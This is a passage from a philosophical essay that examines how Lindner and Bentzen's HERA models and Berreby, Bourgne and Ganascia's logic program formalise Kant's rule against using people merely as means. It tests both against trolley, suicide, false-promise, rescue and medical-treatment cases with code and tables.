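Thomson considered a simpler test of use that doesn't need a list of effects. An agent uses the one to save the five only if she couldn't have saved them had the one gone out of existence just before she started. A surgeon who takes an unwilling person's organs to save five meets this condition, but the bystander at the switch doesn't, because the bystander could have saved the five with no one on the side track. A Kantian causal agency model can express this test if the modeller adds the person's presence as a background fact and checks whether it is a but-for cause of a goal, as the intact bulb was in the light-switch case. By this test the usher doesn't use the spectator, since she would have reached the child more easily with no spectator in the way.

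Thomson thought this test too simple because of a variant in which the side track curves round and rejoins the main one. If the bystander turns the trolley, it hits a man on the side track who is heavy enough to stop it. Without him, it would run round the loop and kill the five from the other side. So the bystander needs him, just as the surgeon needs the person with the organs. Yet Thomson could not believe that a bit of extra track makes a major moral difference, and she held in 1985 that the bystander may turn the trolley here too.

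Kleingeld sharpens the problem by putting a drawbridge in the section of track between the man and the five. With the bridge down, the loop is complete. With it up, the trolley could never reach the five that way. In equations:

```
hit      := turn
oneDead  := hit
fiveLive := turn ∧ (hit ∨ bridgeUp)
```

If the model records the collision as bad for the man, as it did for the footbridge, then under Reading 1 the bystander uses him when the bridge is down, because removing the collision kills the five. She doesn't use him when the bridge is up, because removing the collision then makes no difference to the five. Yet she does the same thing in both cases, and the trolley stops against the same man before reaching the bridge. Thomson called this kind of dependence "thoroughly odd", but some Kantians accept it. Kleingeld cites Samuel Kerstein, who thinks that turning the trolley in the loop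 is wrong because it uses the man merely as a means. Anyone who adopts Reading 1 and records the collision this way has to agree with Kerstein.

Kleingeld argues that we should examine the agent's reasoning rather than the causal relation between the man's death and the rescue. In her view, an agent uses someone if she believes she can reach her end by using him and does so for that reason. Kleingeld describes two bystanders at the loop. Tili sees that the heavy man would stop the trolley and turns it to use him for that. Manuela is committed to not using people without their consent. She sees that one person will die on one side and five on the other, and turns the trolley to the side where fewer die. She knows that the man's body will stop it, but Kleingeld argues that this is only a prediction, which Manuela could have made before noticing the five. On this account, only Tili uses the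 man.

A fair objection is that Manuela's belief that turning the trolley will save the five is true only because the man's body will stop it, so it is hard to see how his body can stay out of her plan once she has thought it through. Kleingeld grants that she couldn't have saved them without him, but points out that in Thomson's loop the bodies of the five would also stop the trolley before it reached the man. Commentators generally deny that a bystander who does nothing is using the five to protect him, and Kleingeld thinks that Manuela, likewise, isn't using the man. The parallel is good, but it leaves open whether Manuela could think her plan through without making his body part of it.

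Either way, a Kantian causal agency model can't represent the disagreement. The action, equations, effects and goal are the same for Tili and Manuela, so the program returns the same result for both. Adding the collision to Tili's goals doesn't help, because under Reading 1 Manuela would still be using the man. The model lacks a list of the steps an agent is counting on, as distinct from the steps that in fact lead to her goal.

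### Failed rescues and unnecessary ones

Reading 1 has a more serious problem when the agent's plan fails. Suppose the trolley in the footbridge case is going so fast that it kills the man and then the five as well. A but-for cause and its effect must both be facts, but here the goal of saving the five is never reached. Nothing causes it, so under Reading 1 the agent hasn't used anyone, wherever the modeller records the harm. The same is true of a swindler whose false promise gets him no money. Reading 2 avoids this problem because it doesn't mention the goal.

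Lindner and Bentzen have a partial defence. Their models represent what the agent considers possible, so a modeller could evaluate the push in the situation the pusher expects, where it works. But if the pusher is unsure whether it will work, she uses the man in one of the situations she considers possible and not in the other. The definitions give a result for each situation separately, with no rule for combining them.

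Overdetermination causes a similar failure even when the rescue succeeds. Put a safety barrier on the line below the footbridge that drops if nothing else has stopped the trolley:

```
blocked      := push
barrierDrops := ¬blocked
fiveLive     := blocked ∨ barrierDrops
```

The agent pushes the man, his body stops the trolley and the barrier stays up. If an intervention removes either the push or the blocking, the barrier drops and the five live anyway. Neither is a but-for cause of the rescue, so under Reading 1 the agent doesn't use the man, even though she threw him off a bridge to stop the trolley with his body. She is cleared because the barrier made his death unnecessary. If she doesn't know about the barrier, the modeller can leave it out, and then she does use him. Reading 1 can therefore give a more lenient result when she knows the barrier would save the five and pushes him anyway.

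Reading 2 still works in the barrier case, because the push still causes the death. It fails when the victim would die anyway, as in Lindner and Bentzen's example, where someone shoots a poisoned man. If the modeller records only the death as bad for him, the shot causes nothing that affects him. The shooter then uses no one under either reading, and the program permits the shooting.

The HERA literature included a case of this kind from the start. Lindner and colleagues modelled an overloaded boat whose crew can save three passengers by throwing the biggest one into the sea. He would drown with the others if the boat sank, so throwing him overboard isn't a but-for cause of his death, and their version of the doctrine of double effect therefore permitted it. If only his death were recorded as bad for him, neither Kantian reading would count him as used. Thomson's test gives the same answer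 for the better reason that the others would have been safe had he never been aboard.

Richer definitions of causation handle many of these cases. Halpern's definition of an actual cause, which *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (2025) restates, also intervenes on the suspected cause, but it lets the tester hold some other variables at their actual values. On the footbridge, the barrier never dropped. If we hold barrierDrops at false and then remove the blocking, the five die, so the blocking was a cause of their survival and the agent used the man. This works only if the model has a variable for the barrier's dropping. If the modeller treats the barrier as a background fact that would save the five on its own, they survive without the blocking even when the barrier is held at its actual value, and the blocking doesn't count as a cause by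 itself.

Sarmiento and colleagues instead implement the lawyer Richard Wright's NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the effect. They illustrate it with a speaker factory and a medicine factory on a lake. Either factory's waste water would by itself make the lake too dirty for the village's treatment plant. If the speaker factory starts a few hours earlier, it alone is a cause of the village losing its water, but if they start together, both are causes. Under the plain but-for test, neither factory on its own is a cause in either case. Sarmiento and colleagues regard the inability to handle such cases as an important limitation of computational ethics generally, and they prove that their logic program computes exactly the causes their definition specifies.

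One of these definitions could reasonably be swapped into Reading 1, and the rest of the Kantian model would allow it, but there is no agreed definition to use. According to *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026), nobody can show that a definition of actual cause matches intuition, except perhaps through examples. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that some authors have stopped looking for a single definition and argue for several. None of them would help with the failed rescue, because a goal that never came about has no causes. An account based on what the agent believes and intends, like Kleingeld's, handles both the barrier case and the failed rescue, because the pusher was counting on the man's body in each.

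### Doing nothing

Lindner and Bentzen also model a man, Bob, who could save Alice from drowning and doesn't. There are two actions, rescue and refrain, and one equation:

```
drown := accident ∧ ¬rescue
```

Drowning is bad for Alice and not drowning is good for her. Bob refrains from rescuing her, and she drowns. To test whether refraining caused her drowning, the program sets refrain to false but does not set rescue to true, because rescue is a separate variable. Alice still drowns, so refraining isn't a but-for cause, and Bob treats no one as a means under either reading.

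Now change the equation to

```
drown := accident ∧ refrain
```

Setting refrain to false saves Alice, so refraining causes her to drown. Under Reading 2, Bob uses her, and refraining is forbidden because it has no goals that could benefit her. Under Reading 1, refraining remains permitted because an action without goals can't use anyone for the sake of a goal.

The two equations give the same result in every situation Lindner and Bentzen allow. Exactly one of the two actions is true in each situation, so "Bob refrains" and "Bob doesn't rescue" always have the same truth value. The equations differ only under an intervention that makes Bob neither rescue nor refrain. Observing drownings therefore couldn't show which equation is right, but under Reading 2 the choice between them determines whether Bob is permitted to stand by.

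No single equation makes refraining a cause of the drowning and rescuing a cause of Alice's survival. Refraining causes the drowning only if she lives in the impossible situation where Bob does neither, and rescuing causes her survival only if she drowns in it. Under the second equation, if Bob jumps in and pulls her out, he has not saved her by the but-for test. A modeller can get both results by dropping the variable refrain and using the negated fact ¬rescue in its place. Olson does something similar in the logic for universal law, where omitting an action is simply not doing it and an omission can be a cause, but adds that philosophers still dispute whether omissions cause anything.

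By convention, HERA gives refraining its own variable, which never appears in an equation, so refraining causes nothing except itself. Lindner and colleagues adopt this convention because the negation of one action doesn't identify refraining when there are more than two options, and because they want their models to distinguish causing harm from letting it happen. The convention also helps under Reading 2. If the lever model made the deaths of the five depend on refraining, pulling would use person 6 and refraining would use the other five. The agent's goals would benefit none of the people she used, so both options would be forbidden. Under the convention, refraining is permissible as long as the modeller doesn't list it as affecting someone directly.

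The drawback is that an agent can never use someone by refraining from helping him. In a case of Foot's, we are about to give food to a starving beggar but decide against it because medical researchers need bodies. She suspects that people would regard this as a violation of the duty not to injure rather than of the duty to help, since we are aiming at his death. In a model of the case, the beggar dies if he is starving and nobody feeds him, his death provides the body, and the body is the goal of refraining. If refraining can cause his death, we use him under both readings. Under HERA's convention it can't, so we use him under neither, although we withhold the food so that he will die.

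## Treated as an end: the permissibility rule and Kant's four cases

Using a person need not wrong them, so Lindner and Bentzen's rule has a second test, which determines whether the agent also treats that person as an end. This test looks only at her goals. Below, G(a) is the set of goals listed for action a, and ▷+ and ▷− mean "affects for the better" and "affects for the worse":

```
End(p):     some g in G(a) has g ▷+ p,  and no g in G(a) has g ▷− p
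Permitted:  for every patient p, if Means(p) then End(p)
```

An agent treats someone as an end if at least one of her goals is good for that person and none of her goals is bad for them. Her action is permissible if she treats as an end everyone she treats as a means. The rule has two versions, one for each reading of "treats as a means" (Reading 1 and Reading 2), and both use the same definition of treating someone as an end.

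That definition depends only on the goal list and the affect relation, not on the causal equations. A goal therefore counts in a person's favour whether or not the agent achieves it, and even if her action has no influence on it. Ignoring success seems right for a Kantian, since Kant thought that a good will would "shine like a jewel" even if it were powerless to achieve its aims (*Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But counting goals that the action doesn't influence causes trouble, as the flowers example below shows.

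Lindner and Bentzen give two main reasons why the rule might forbid an action. Either the agent uses someone whom her goals leave out, or she acts for a goal that harms someone. Strictly, a harmful goal counts against the action only if the action achieves it. An achieved goal is an effect of the action and a cause of itself, so under both readings the agent uses everyone whom it affects. If she shoots at a man to kill him but misses, she uses nobody, provided that the modeller has recorded only his death as bad for him, and the program permits the attempt.

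### Suicide and amputation

In Lindner and Bentzen's first example, Bob is in so much pain that he wants to end his life. They set this beside a man who has a leg amputated in order to survive:

| | Suicide | Amputation |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | dead := suicide | survives := amputate |
| Effects on Bob | suicide (+) | amputate (−), survives (+) |
| Goal | dead | survives |
| Does Bob use himself? | yes | yes |
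| Does he treat himself as an end? | no | yes |
| Verdict | forbidden | permitted |

In both cases the action affects Bob and brings about his goal, so he uses himself under either reading. Surviving is good for him, so the amputation passes the end test. Death has no entry in the affect relation, so no goal of the suicide benefits him, and the suicide fails the test. Recording the suicide itself as bad for him would not change the result, because the test applies only to goals.

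Lindner and Bentzen leave out an entry for death because Bob will no longer exist and so can't benefit from it. This fits poorly with their lever model, in which not surviving is bad for person 6. If death can make someone worse off, it can presumably also make someone better off. Marking Bob's death as bad for him would make the two models consistent, and the rule would still forbid the suicide. But a modeller who thinks death can be a mercy would mark it as good for him, and then the rule would permit the suicide.

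The more serious difficulty is the goal. Kant doesn't describe the man as aiming at death. The man uses himself for "the preservation of a bearable condition up to the end of life". Lindner and Bentzen's own story also starts from pain that Bob wants to escape, but their model has no variable for the pain. Here is a model that includes it:

```
dead   := suicide
relief := dead
Effects on Bob:  suicide (−), dead (−), relief (+)
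Goal:            relief
```

Bob still uses himself, but now his goal is good for him. His death is bad for him, but it is only a means to the goal, so the end test doesn't count it and the rule permits the suicide. Formally, this case is like the amputation, since Bob does something bad for himself to get something good for himself. Renaming the variables doesn't change the verdict, so the program can't treat the two cases differently.

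Kant's phrase describes the condition of a man who is still alive and whose remaining life stays bearable because he will cut it short, and that man can benefit. The last plus sign would be a mistake if the relief were supposed to come after death, since the dead feel no relief.

Formosa's reconstruction offers a better reply, because it grants that the man benefits. On that account, his suicide is wrong because rational capacities are worth incomparably more than comfort. The affect relation contains only plus and minus signs, so a modeller can't encode that comparison. For the same reason, the encoding misses several other duties to oneself that Formosa discusses. Kant condemned drinking oneself into a stupor, selling a tooth to be implanted in someone else's mouth, and being castrated for a singing career. All three are bad for the person in some way but serve a goal that is good for him,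 so the rule permits them.

The rule is much stricter about self-sacrifice for others. Formosa's soldier throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. If the modeller records covering the grenade as bad for him, the rule forbids it under both readings, because he uses himself as a means to his comrades' survival and his goal benefits only them. (If only his death is recorded as bad, Reading 1 permits his act, as it permits the push on the footbridge.) The rule therefore allows a man to kill himself to escape pain but not to save his friends, which is the reverse of what Formosa takes Kant's principle to imply.

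### Flowers for Alice, and padded goals

Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy when she sees how thrilled Alice is:

```
aliceHappy := giveFlowers
celiaHappy := aliceHappy
Effects:  aliceHappy (Alice, +),  celiaHappy (Celia, +)
Goal:     celiaHappy
```

Alice's happiness affects Alice and brings about Bob's goal, so he uses her under both readings. His only goal doesn't affect her, so he doesn't treat her as an end, and the rule forbids the gift. His goal benefits Celia, so his treatment of her satisfies the rule. Lindner and Bentzen call the gift immoral even though it makes everyone better off. They point out that utilitarianism and the doctrine of double effect would permit it, and that no other moral principle formalized by then could condemn an act that harms nobody. The example has become the standard introduction to their models, and the University of Edinburgh slides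 use it to demonstrate the Kantian part of HERA.

The flowers example isolates the rule's distinctive requirement that Alice must matter to Bob in her own right, though "immoral" seems a strong word for giving flowers slightly insincerely. Whether the definition captures this requirement depends on what counts as a goal.

Lindner and Bentzen's second model adds aliceHappy to Bob's goals and keeps the flowers, equations and effects the same. Bob now treats Alice as an end, and the rule permits the gift. The added goal is supposed to represent a change in his attitude, but in a sense he already had that goal, because he can please Celia only by pleasing Alice. The goal list doesn't separate what someone wants for its own sake from what he wants for the sake of something else. If both belong on the list, the first model was incomplete, and Bob was never using Alice merely as a means. If only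 things wanted for their own sake belong there, the modeller needs some evidence that Bob cares about Alice's happiness apart from Celia's.

The obvious evidence would be whether Bob would still give Alice the flowers if Celia were away. Lindner and Bentzen's models can't show this, because they calculate the consequences of an action but take the action itself as given, with no equation connecting it to the agent's reasons. A modeller could add an equation that makes Bob's choice depend on whether Celia is watching, but it would describe Bob's psychology rather than the consequences of what he does.

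The same weakness allows a modeller to add irrelevant goals to almost any action. In the footbridge case, a modeller could add a consequence called worldPeace, mark it as good for every patient and list it as a goal of pushing the man. The push doesn't affect world peace, but the definition doesn't require it to. At least one goal is now good for the man, and none is bad for him, so the rule permits the push. When an action has this added goal, the rule forbids it only if one of its goals is bad for someone the agent uses.

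HERA's 2017 models and JUNO require that an action causally influence its goals. This excludes world peace but not Alice's happiness, which is a real effect of the flowers. Most acts of using someone have some good side effect for that person, and a modeller who wants a lenient verdict can list it as a goal.

The definition isn't to blame for false entries, since any program gives bad verdicts on bad descriptions. But with padding, an outsider may be unable to check whether the entries are false. Two people could agree about everything Bob did and everything that followed, yet disagree about his goals, and the verdict depends on who is right.

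### The false promise

Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice, intending to keep the money forever. Lindner and Bentzen's model is:

```
keepsMoney := borrow
Effects:  borrow     (Bob, +), (Alice, −)
          keepsMoney (Bob, +), (Alice, −)
Goal:     keepsMoney
```

Borrowing affects Alice and brings about Bob's goal, so he uses her under both readings. Neither half of the end test is satisfied, because his goal isn't good for her and is in fact bad for her. The rule forbids the loan. Bob also uses himself, but he gains from his goal, so he causes no further problem. (Lindner and Bentzen's conference paper lists both Alice and Bob as patients. Another version lists only Alice, although their definition requires the agent to be included. The verdict is the same.)

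The model of the false promise has no variable for what Bob told Alice or for what she believed. If the action were called "steal" instead of "borrow", the model would describe a theft. The rule therefore forbids the false promise only because it costs Alice 100 dollars. Kant objects that the lender can't agree to what the borrower is doing, and this would still be true if the lie left her better off. But the encoding would permit such a lie if her benefit were one of the liar's goals.

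The verdict also depends on where in the chain of consequences the modeller places the goal. Suppose the modeller lists a cure as the only goal of Bob, the borrower who wants the money for cancer research. A cure is good for Alice, as it is for everyone. Losing her money is still bad for her, but it is no longer part of the goal, so Bob treats her as an end and the rule permits his false promise. The modeller doesn't have to pad the example to get this result, because a cure may really be what Bob wants.

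Lindner and Bentzen could condemn Bob's borrowing by counting keeping the money among his goals, since he needs it for the research. But then they would have to count everything an agent does to reach her final goal as a goal too. The amputation would become a goal of the man who loses his leg, and the rule would forbid it if the modeller marks it as bad for him.

### Goals that are bad for someone

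Padding does not work against the other half of the end test, which excludes anyone whom a goal harms. Suppose Ann shoots Carl in revenge:

```
dead := shoot
Effects:  dead (Carl, −)
Goal:     dead
```

Ann's action achieves a goal that affects Carl, so she uses him under both readings. His death is bad for him, so she doesn't treat him as an end, and adding world peace to her goals wouldn't change that. This is the encoding's most robust verdict, but its robustness depends on the harm being the goal. If Ann kills Carl for his money, his death is a means to the inheritance. The rule still forbids the killing because the inheritance doesn't benefit him, but adding a single goal, such as sparing him a painful old age, would make it permissible.

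The ban on harmful goals also rules out some innocent ones. Formosa borrows an example from Samuel Kerstein in which two tennis players, Pete and Andre, meet in a final that each wants to win. If Pete wins, he has achieved a goal that is bad for Andre, so under the rule he shouldn't have played. A modeller could avoid this result by not counting the loss as bad for Andre, but it obviously is bad for him.

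The same problem arises in courts. A criminal could use Lindner and Bentzen's rule against his judge, just as he could use the Golden Rule. If the judge's goal is to imprison him, her goal is bad for him. If her only goal is public safety, she uses his imprisonment to achieve it without benefiting him. Under the rule, she may sentence him only if she aims at something good for him, such as his reform, and doesn't aim at the imprisonment itself.

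Lindner and Bentzen accept that the rule is this demanding, and give self-defence as an example. Suppose Ann shoves a would-be murderer away. The shove is bad for him and causes her to survive, so she uses him, just as the usher uses the spectator. Her survival does him no good, so to act permissibly she needs another goal that does. They suggest the goal of keeping him out of jail. Under this rule, someone defending her life must act partly for her attacker's sake, and she can't also aim to have him punished.

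Formosa's account of self-defence doesn't require this. The attacker has forced a violent interaction on Ann, and he can't complain if she responds on the terms he has set. This seems much closer to what most people think, but the account depends on who attacked whom. In a Kantian causal agency model, only the agent acts. The modeller could record the attack as a background fact, but neither half of the end test would use it.

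Under Reading 1, whether the taxi passenger needs to include the driver's earnings among his goals depends on which effects the modeller records. If the modeller records that the work of driving affects the driver, the passenger uses him, because the journey depends on that work. If the modeller records only the fare, which the passenger pays on arrival, the fare is a side effect and the passenger may ignore the driver altogether. Under Reading 2, the passenger uses the driver either way.

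According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a passenger treats a driver permissibly if he behaves in a way the driver could consent to, for instance by paying an agreed price. A passenger who pays in full but doesn't care whether the driver makes a living would fail Lindner and Bentzen's test. The test counts a goal whether or not the passenger achieves it, so a passenger who sincerely wants the driver to earn money but finds at the end of the ride that he left his wallet at home would pass, even though the driver would surely prefer the one who paid.

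### Helping others

Kant's other two cases concern wide duties, and Lindner and Bentzen find his arguments for these vaguer and harder to handle. They use the drowning case for the duty to help others. Under their equations, Bob uses nobody by doing nothing, so the rule permits it.

Kant's own principle is broader than Lindner and Bentzen's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on treating persons as means explains, he held that treating people as ends is both necessary and sufficient for treating them permissibly. Lindner and Bentzen require it only towards people whom the agent uses. If they dropped this condition and required agents to treat every patient as an end, Bob would have no permissible action in their drowning model. Refraining would be forbidden because it has no goals and so benefits nobody. The rescue would also be forbidden, because its only goal is that Alice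 not drown, which doesn't benefit Bob, who is a patient too.

They instead add a second rule, which they call the meritorious principle:

```
Among the permitted actions, choose an action a that maximizes
the number of patients p for whom some g in G(a) has g ▷+ p
```

Rescuing Alice has a goal that benefits one person and refraining has no such goal, so Bob should rescue her. If several actions tie, he can choose freely or at random.

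The meritorious principle comes from Kant's remark that people should try to further the ends of others as far as they can, which sounds like a call to maximize when taken alone. But Kant also wrote in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that the law in such cases prescribes only the maxim of actions and can't specify how much one should do. Formosa takes this to mean that other people's happiness gives everyone sufficient but not decisive reasons to promote it, so a person may sometimes put other ends first. The meritorious principle doesn't allow that. Someone who spends Saturday reading when she could be helping two neighbours violates it. This makes it stricter than Kant's strict duties, which rule out some acts and leave a person free to choose among the rest. Some of Kant's readers do defend maximizing, and Formosa mentions David Cummiskey's *Kantian Consequentialism* as an alternative interpretation,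 but thinks Kant clearly rejected the idea that wide duties require particular acts.

This problem is hard to see in the drowning case because latitude seems least appropriate in cases like this. Most people think Bob has to rescue Alice immediately if he can. Kant's own example is a prosperous man who makes it his policy not to help anyone, and a model of a single choice can't represent a policy.

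The principle also depends on Lindner and Bentzen's decision to give refraining no goals. Kant's man has comforts to enjoy, so suppose Bob is having lunch on the beach:

```
enjoysLunch := stay
Effects:  enjoysLunch (Bob, +)
Goal:     enjoysLunch
```

Staying now has a goal that benefits one patient, Bob, and rescuing Alice has a goal that benefits one patient, Alice, so the two actions tie and Bob may let her drown. Kant would not have counted the lunch, since he argued that people can't have a duty to promote their own happiness, which they are already inclined to pursue. The principle would be closer to Kant if it counted only other people. Lindner and Bentzen also mention a possible extra condition, that the agent should prevent as many people as possible from being harmed by circumstances. They say both conditions give the same result in their example, but in the lunch example the extra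 condition would break the tie in Alice's favour.

Counting people in this way has several other consequences. The importance of each goal isn't weighed, so if Bob has to choose between rescuing Alice and buying ice cream for two children, under the principle he should buy the ice cream. Actual outcomes don't matter either. Suppose Alice and Carl are drowning, and Bob can either swim out and save Alice or take a boat with a broken engine, hoping to save both. Even if, according to the equations, taking the boat saves nobody, he should take it, because it has two intended beneficiaries and swimming has one. Each additional person a modeller can work into the goals also raises an action's score.

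In Lindner and Bentzen's model, rescuing Alice does Bob no harm. The most damaging change is to suppose that the rescue ruins his suit and to record it as bad for him. Bob then uses himself to save Alice, and his goal benefits only her, so he isn't treating himself as an end. The rule forbids the rescue under both readings. Since the meritorious principle chooses only among permitted actions, Bob should stay on the beach. The rule likewise forbids people to give money to charity unless they also expect to benefit.

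The rule forbids this rescue for the same reason it forbids suicide. Bob is one of the patients, and he may not use himself for a goal that does him no good. Exempting agents from the rule would permit rescues that harm the rescuer, but it would also permit the suicide.

Kant asks people to make one another's ends their own, which suggests a more Kantian solution. If Bob has made Alice's survival his own end, perhaps it is good for him too, and the modeller should add that entry. The rescue is then permissible whatever happens to his suit, and the soldier may throw himself on the grenade. But the entry is plausible only if achieving an adopted end is good for the person who adopted it. If that is true in general, Bob's death is good for him in the original suicide model, because it was his goal, and no one could fail to treat himself as an end by successfully pursuing his own goals. To allow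 self-sacrifice and still condemn suicide, the encoding needs a way to distinguish good ends from bad ones, which the definition of an end was supposed to provide.

### Neglected talents

Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that they cannot handle Kant's remaining case. Bob could become a great artist, but he wonders whether he may be lazy and enjoy life instead. In their terms the choice looks like this:

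```
enjoysLife := relax
makesArt   := practise
Effects:  enjoysLife (Bob, +),  makesArt (Bob, +)
Goals:    relax: enjoysLife    practise: makesArt
```

Lindner and Bentzen's definitions of being treated as a means count good effects as well as bad ones, so Bob does use himself in this model. They say the definitions don't cover him, because his laziness isn't to anyone's disadvantage. Relaxing and practising are both permissible because he benefits from each. The meritorious principle can't separate them either, since each has one beneficiary. Adding an audience that would enjoy his paintings could favour practising, but Lindner and Bentzen rightly refuse to do this, because for Kant developing one's talents is a duty to oneself.

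They say it isn't clear to them what advancing humanity could consist in, beyond the feeling of happiness. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on Kant's moral philosophy suggests an answer by distinguishing three senses in which something can be an end. Some ends are things to bring about, such as losing weight. Others are things not to act against. Most people don't work at producing their self-preservation, for example, but they do avoid picking fights with mobsters. Still others are things to cultivate, such as the playing of someone who wants to be a pianist. On this account, people must not act against humanity, which yields the strict duties, and must also cultivate it, which yields the duty to develop their talents. Humanity is never an end to bring about. Kant writes that we must think of it "not as an end to be effected but as a self-sufficient end".

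Every goal in a Kantian causal agency model is something to bring about. Lindner and Bentzen connect these goals to persons by asking who benefits, so in their model, treating someone as an end means doing something partly for that person's good. This works reasonably well for many wrongs against other people, because someone who acts against another person's humanity often harms him too and rarely has his good in mind. It doesn't help with Kant's case of neglecting one's talents, because relaxing and practising are both good for Bob, but Kant cares that only practising develops his capacities.

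A repair would need to record effects on a person's rational capacities separately from effects on their happiness. Formosa's account suggests what these entries would cover. For Kant, people should cultivate their powers of reason, such as the ability to do philosophy, along with memory, imagination, taste and the powers of the body, in proportions that depend on the life they choose. With these entries, a modeller could also state a better rule for duties to oneself, one that forbids people to destroy or damage their own capacities for a goal that preserves nobody's. The rule would forbid drinking oneself into a stupor and suicide to escape pain. It would permit the amputation, which preserves Bob's capacities, and the soldier's sacrifice, which preserves other people's. It would not forbid selling a tooth, because a person can reason just as well without it. Formosa thinks selling parts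 of one's body is wrong because it expresses disrespect for oneself, and it is hard to see how to derive that from a list of effects.

The talents case would need more than new entries, because Bob does nothing wrong by relaxing for one afternoon. Kant objects to someone who never makes his own development an end. The program would have to require that some choices in a series serve that end, without specifying which ones or how many. Situations in a Kantian causal agency model are separate, and each contains exactly one action, so this would mean extending the models to plans. HERA already has a tutorial on moral planning, so this may be the easier part of the repair. But a gifted pianist who practises for an hour once a year would satisfy a requirement of "some". A modeller could set a minimum, but Kant deliberately didn't, so the number would be the modeller's own choice.

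## The rule that every effect on a person must be an aim

Lindner and Bentzen's rule requires that the agent's goals benefit everyone she uses. A year earlier, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) had proposed a rule about each effect of an action in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*. Their rule forbids an action if any of its effects involves a person and isn't one of the agent's aims. It is one of eight ethical principles in their program, and they present it as only one of many possible translations of Kant's formula.

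Berreby and colleagues were dissatisfied with programs in which the programmer supplies the moral answer. One earlier logic program prohibited intentional killing, but the programmer had to state for each action whether it was an intentional killing. They wanted a program that could work out judgments like this from the facts of the case.

### How the program represents a case

They wrote it in answer set programming, a form of logic programming. A program consists of facts and if-then rules, and a solver computes its answer sets, which are consistent sets of conclusions with at least one rule supporting each conclusion. In these programs, "not X" holds when the program cannot derive X. So the program can treat every action as permissible by default and withdraw that conclusion if a new fact gives a reason against it.

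To represent change over time, Berreby and colleagues use a version of the event calculus, a logical system that tracks fluents. A fluent is a fact that can start or stop being true, such as a patient being ill. Events have preconditions and effects, and a fluent normally stays as it is until an event changes it. Berreby and colleagues add automatic events, such as a patient's death from a drug, which happen without anyone's decision as soon as their preconditions hold. They also simulate each available action separately, so the program can compare actions from the same starting point.

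The program has four layers. The action model computes what happens in each simulation, and the causal model traces which events caused which. The model of the good rates events by the values they display or the rights they violate. The model of the right then applies the ethical principles to evaluate each action. The first two layers contain no ethics, so a modeller can swap one moral theory for another without changing them.

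The program follows causal links forward from the action. An event causes a fluent by making it true, and a fluent causes an event by being one of its preconditions. The model doesn't depend on what would have happened otherwise, so it avoids much of the trouble that but-for causation makes for Reading 1 when an outcome would have happened anyway.

### The rule and the three treatments

Here is the rule, with a comment on each clause. The sign `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and capital letters are variables:

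```
imp(kant,A) :- act(A),                  % A is impermissible if A is an action,
               cons(S,A,T,E),           % event E is a consequence of A,
               effect(E,involves(X)),   % E involves at least one person,
               not aim(A,E).            % and E is not an aim of A.
per(kant,A) :- act(A),                  % An action is permissible
               not imp(kant,A).         % if nothing makes it impermissible.
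```

The second clause covers every event further down the chain, however remote and whether or not it helps the agent, so the rule doesn't represent means. In the third clause, X is a number of people, not a name, so the program can't check whether an event that hurts someone and an event that helps someone concern the same person. The clause also doesn't record whether the involvement is good or bad for anyone. The modeller writes the list of aims in the last clause by hand, as Lindner and Bentzen's modeller does with the goals.

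Berreby and colleagues test all eight principles on a medical dilemma. A doctor who aims to cure a severe disease has three experimental treatments and considers giving one of them to 100 patients. One of the treatments, Gamma, kills 30 patients and cures 50, and 30 of those cures depend on organs from the patients it killed.

| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured (an aim) | 15 | 30 | 50 |
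| Killed (not an aim) | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged (not an aim) | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Cured minus killed | −5 | 5 | 20 |
| Verdict of the Kantian rule | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

In the program, every treatment results in a killing that involves people and isn't an aim, so the rule forbids all the treatments. Gamma is the only treatment that uses the dead, but the rule would forbid it for the same reason even if a modeller deleted the line of code that turns deaths into transplants. The program also has no action for withholding treatment, so the doctor has no permissible option.

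Lindner and Bentzen's Reading 1 can forbid Gamma while permitting Alpha and Beta. Gamma's 30 deaths bring about 30 cures, which are goals, so the doctor uses the patients who die. The deaths under Alpha and Beta are side effects. This result requires the modeller to record the harm against the deaths and to list as goals only the cures that actually happen. If the doctor hopes to cure all 100 patients and the modeller lists a cure for each as a goal, every patient has a goal that would benefit him, and the rule permits Gamma too.

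### Ninety-nine cures and a murder

Suppose a fourth treatment cures 99 patients and leaves one as he was. In the published code, having no effect on someone is itself an event, and that event involves him:

```
effect(null(X,G), involves(X)) :- auto(null(X,G)), X>0.
```

Only cures are aims, so the rule forbids the treatment, but it would permit one that cured all 100 people. By the same reasoning, a doctor may not prescribe a drug that turns out to do nothing.

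The entry for unchanged patients makes more sense elsewhere in the program, where it is used to count people. Berreby and colleagues run the example a second time with a right to life in place of the value of helpfulness. Any event that involves people without violating that right is then good, even if it has no effect on them. Alpha scores 15 + 65 − 20 = 60, against 50 for Beta and 40 for Gamma, so Alpha replaces Gamma as the act-utilitarian choice. But in the Kantian rule, the same entry counts as an effect on the unchanged patients, which the doctor needs to have aimed at.

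A modeller could remove this fault by deleting one line. The other fault is in the rule itself. Suppose Ann shoots Carl because she wants him dead, and nobody else is affected:

```
effect(shoot, wounded).       prec(wounded, die).
effect(die, involves(1)).     aim(shoot, die).
```

Ann shoots Carl out of hatred. His death is her aim and the only consequence that involves a person, so the program permits the shooting. If she shot him for his money, his death would no longer be an aim, and the program would forbid the shooting.

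The same thing can happen with the three treatments. The rule forbids a doctor who regrets the 20 deaths under Alpha from giving it. If she instead wants those 20 patients to die and the other 65 to stay ill, everything that happens to anyone is one of her aims, and the rule permits her to give it.

Lindner and Bentzen's rule forbids Ann's revenge because their end test excludes anyone whom a goal harms. Berreby and colleagues' rule has no such condition, so making a person's fate one's aim counts as treating the person as an end. Kant's objective ends limit what people may do in pursuit of their aims, but being Ann's target doesn't make Carl a limit on what she may do.

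### The journal version

In *Cadre déclaratif modulaire d'évaluation d'actions selon différents principes éthiques*, a longer French version from 2018, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia rebuilt the example. The disease now has six variants, and a patient's variant determines how he reacts to each treatment. The totals are the same, and the text of the Kantian rule differs only in notation, but three definitions around it have changed.

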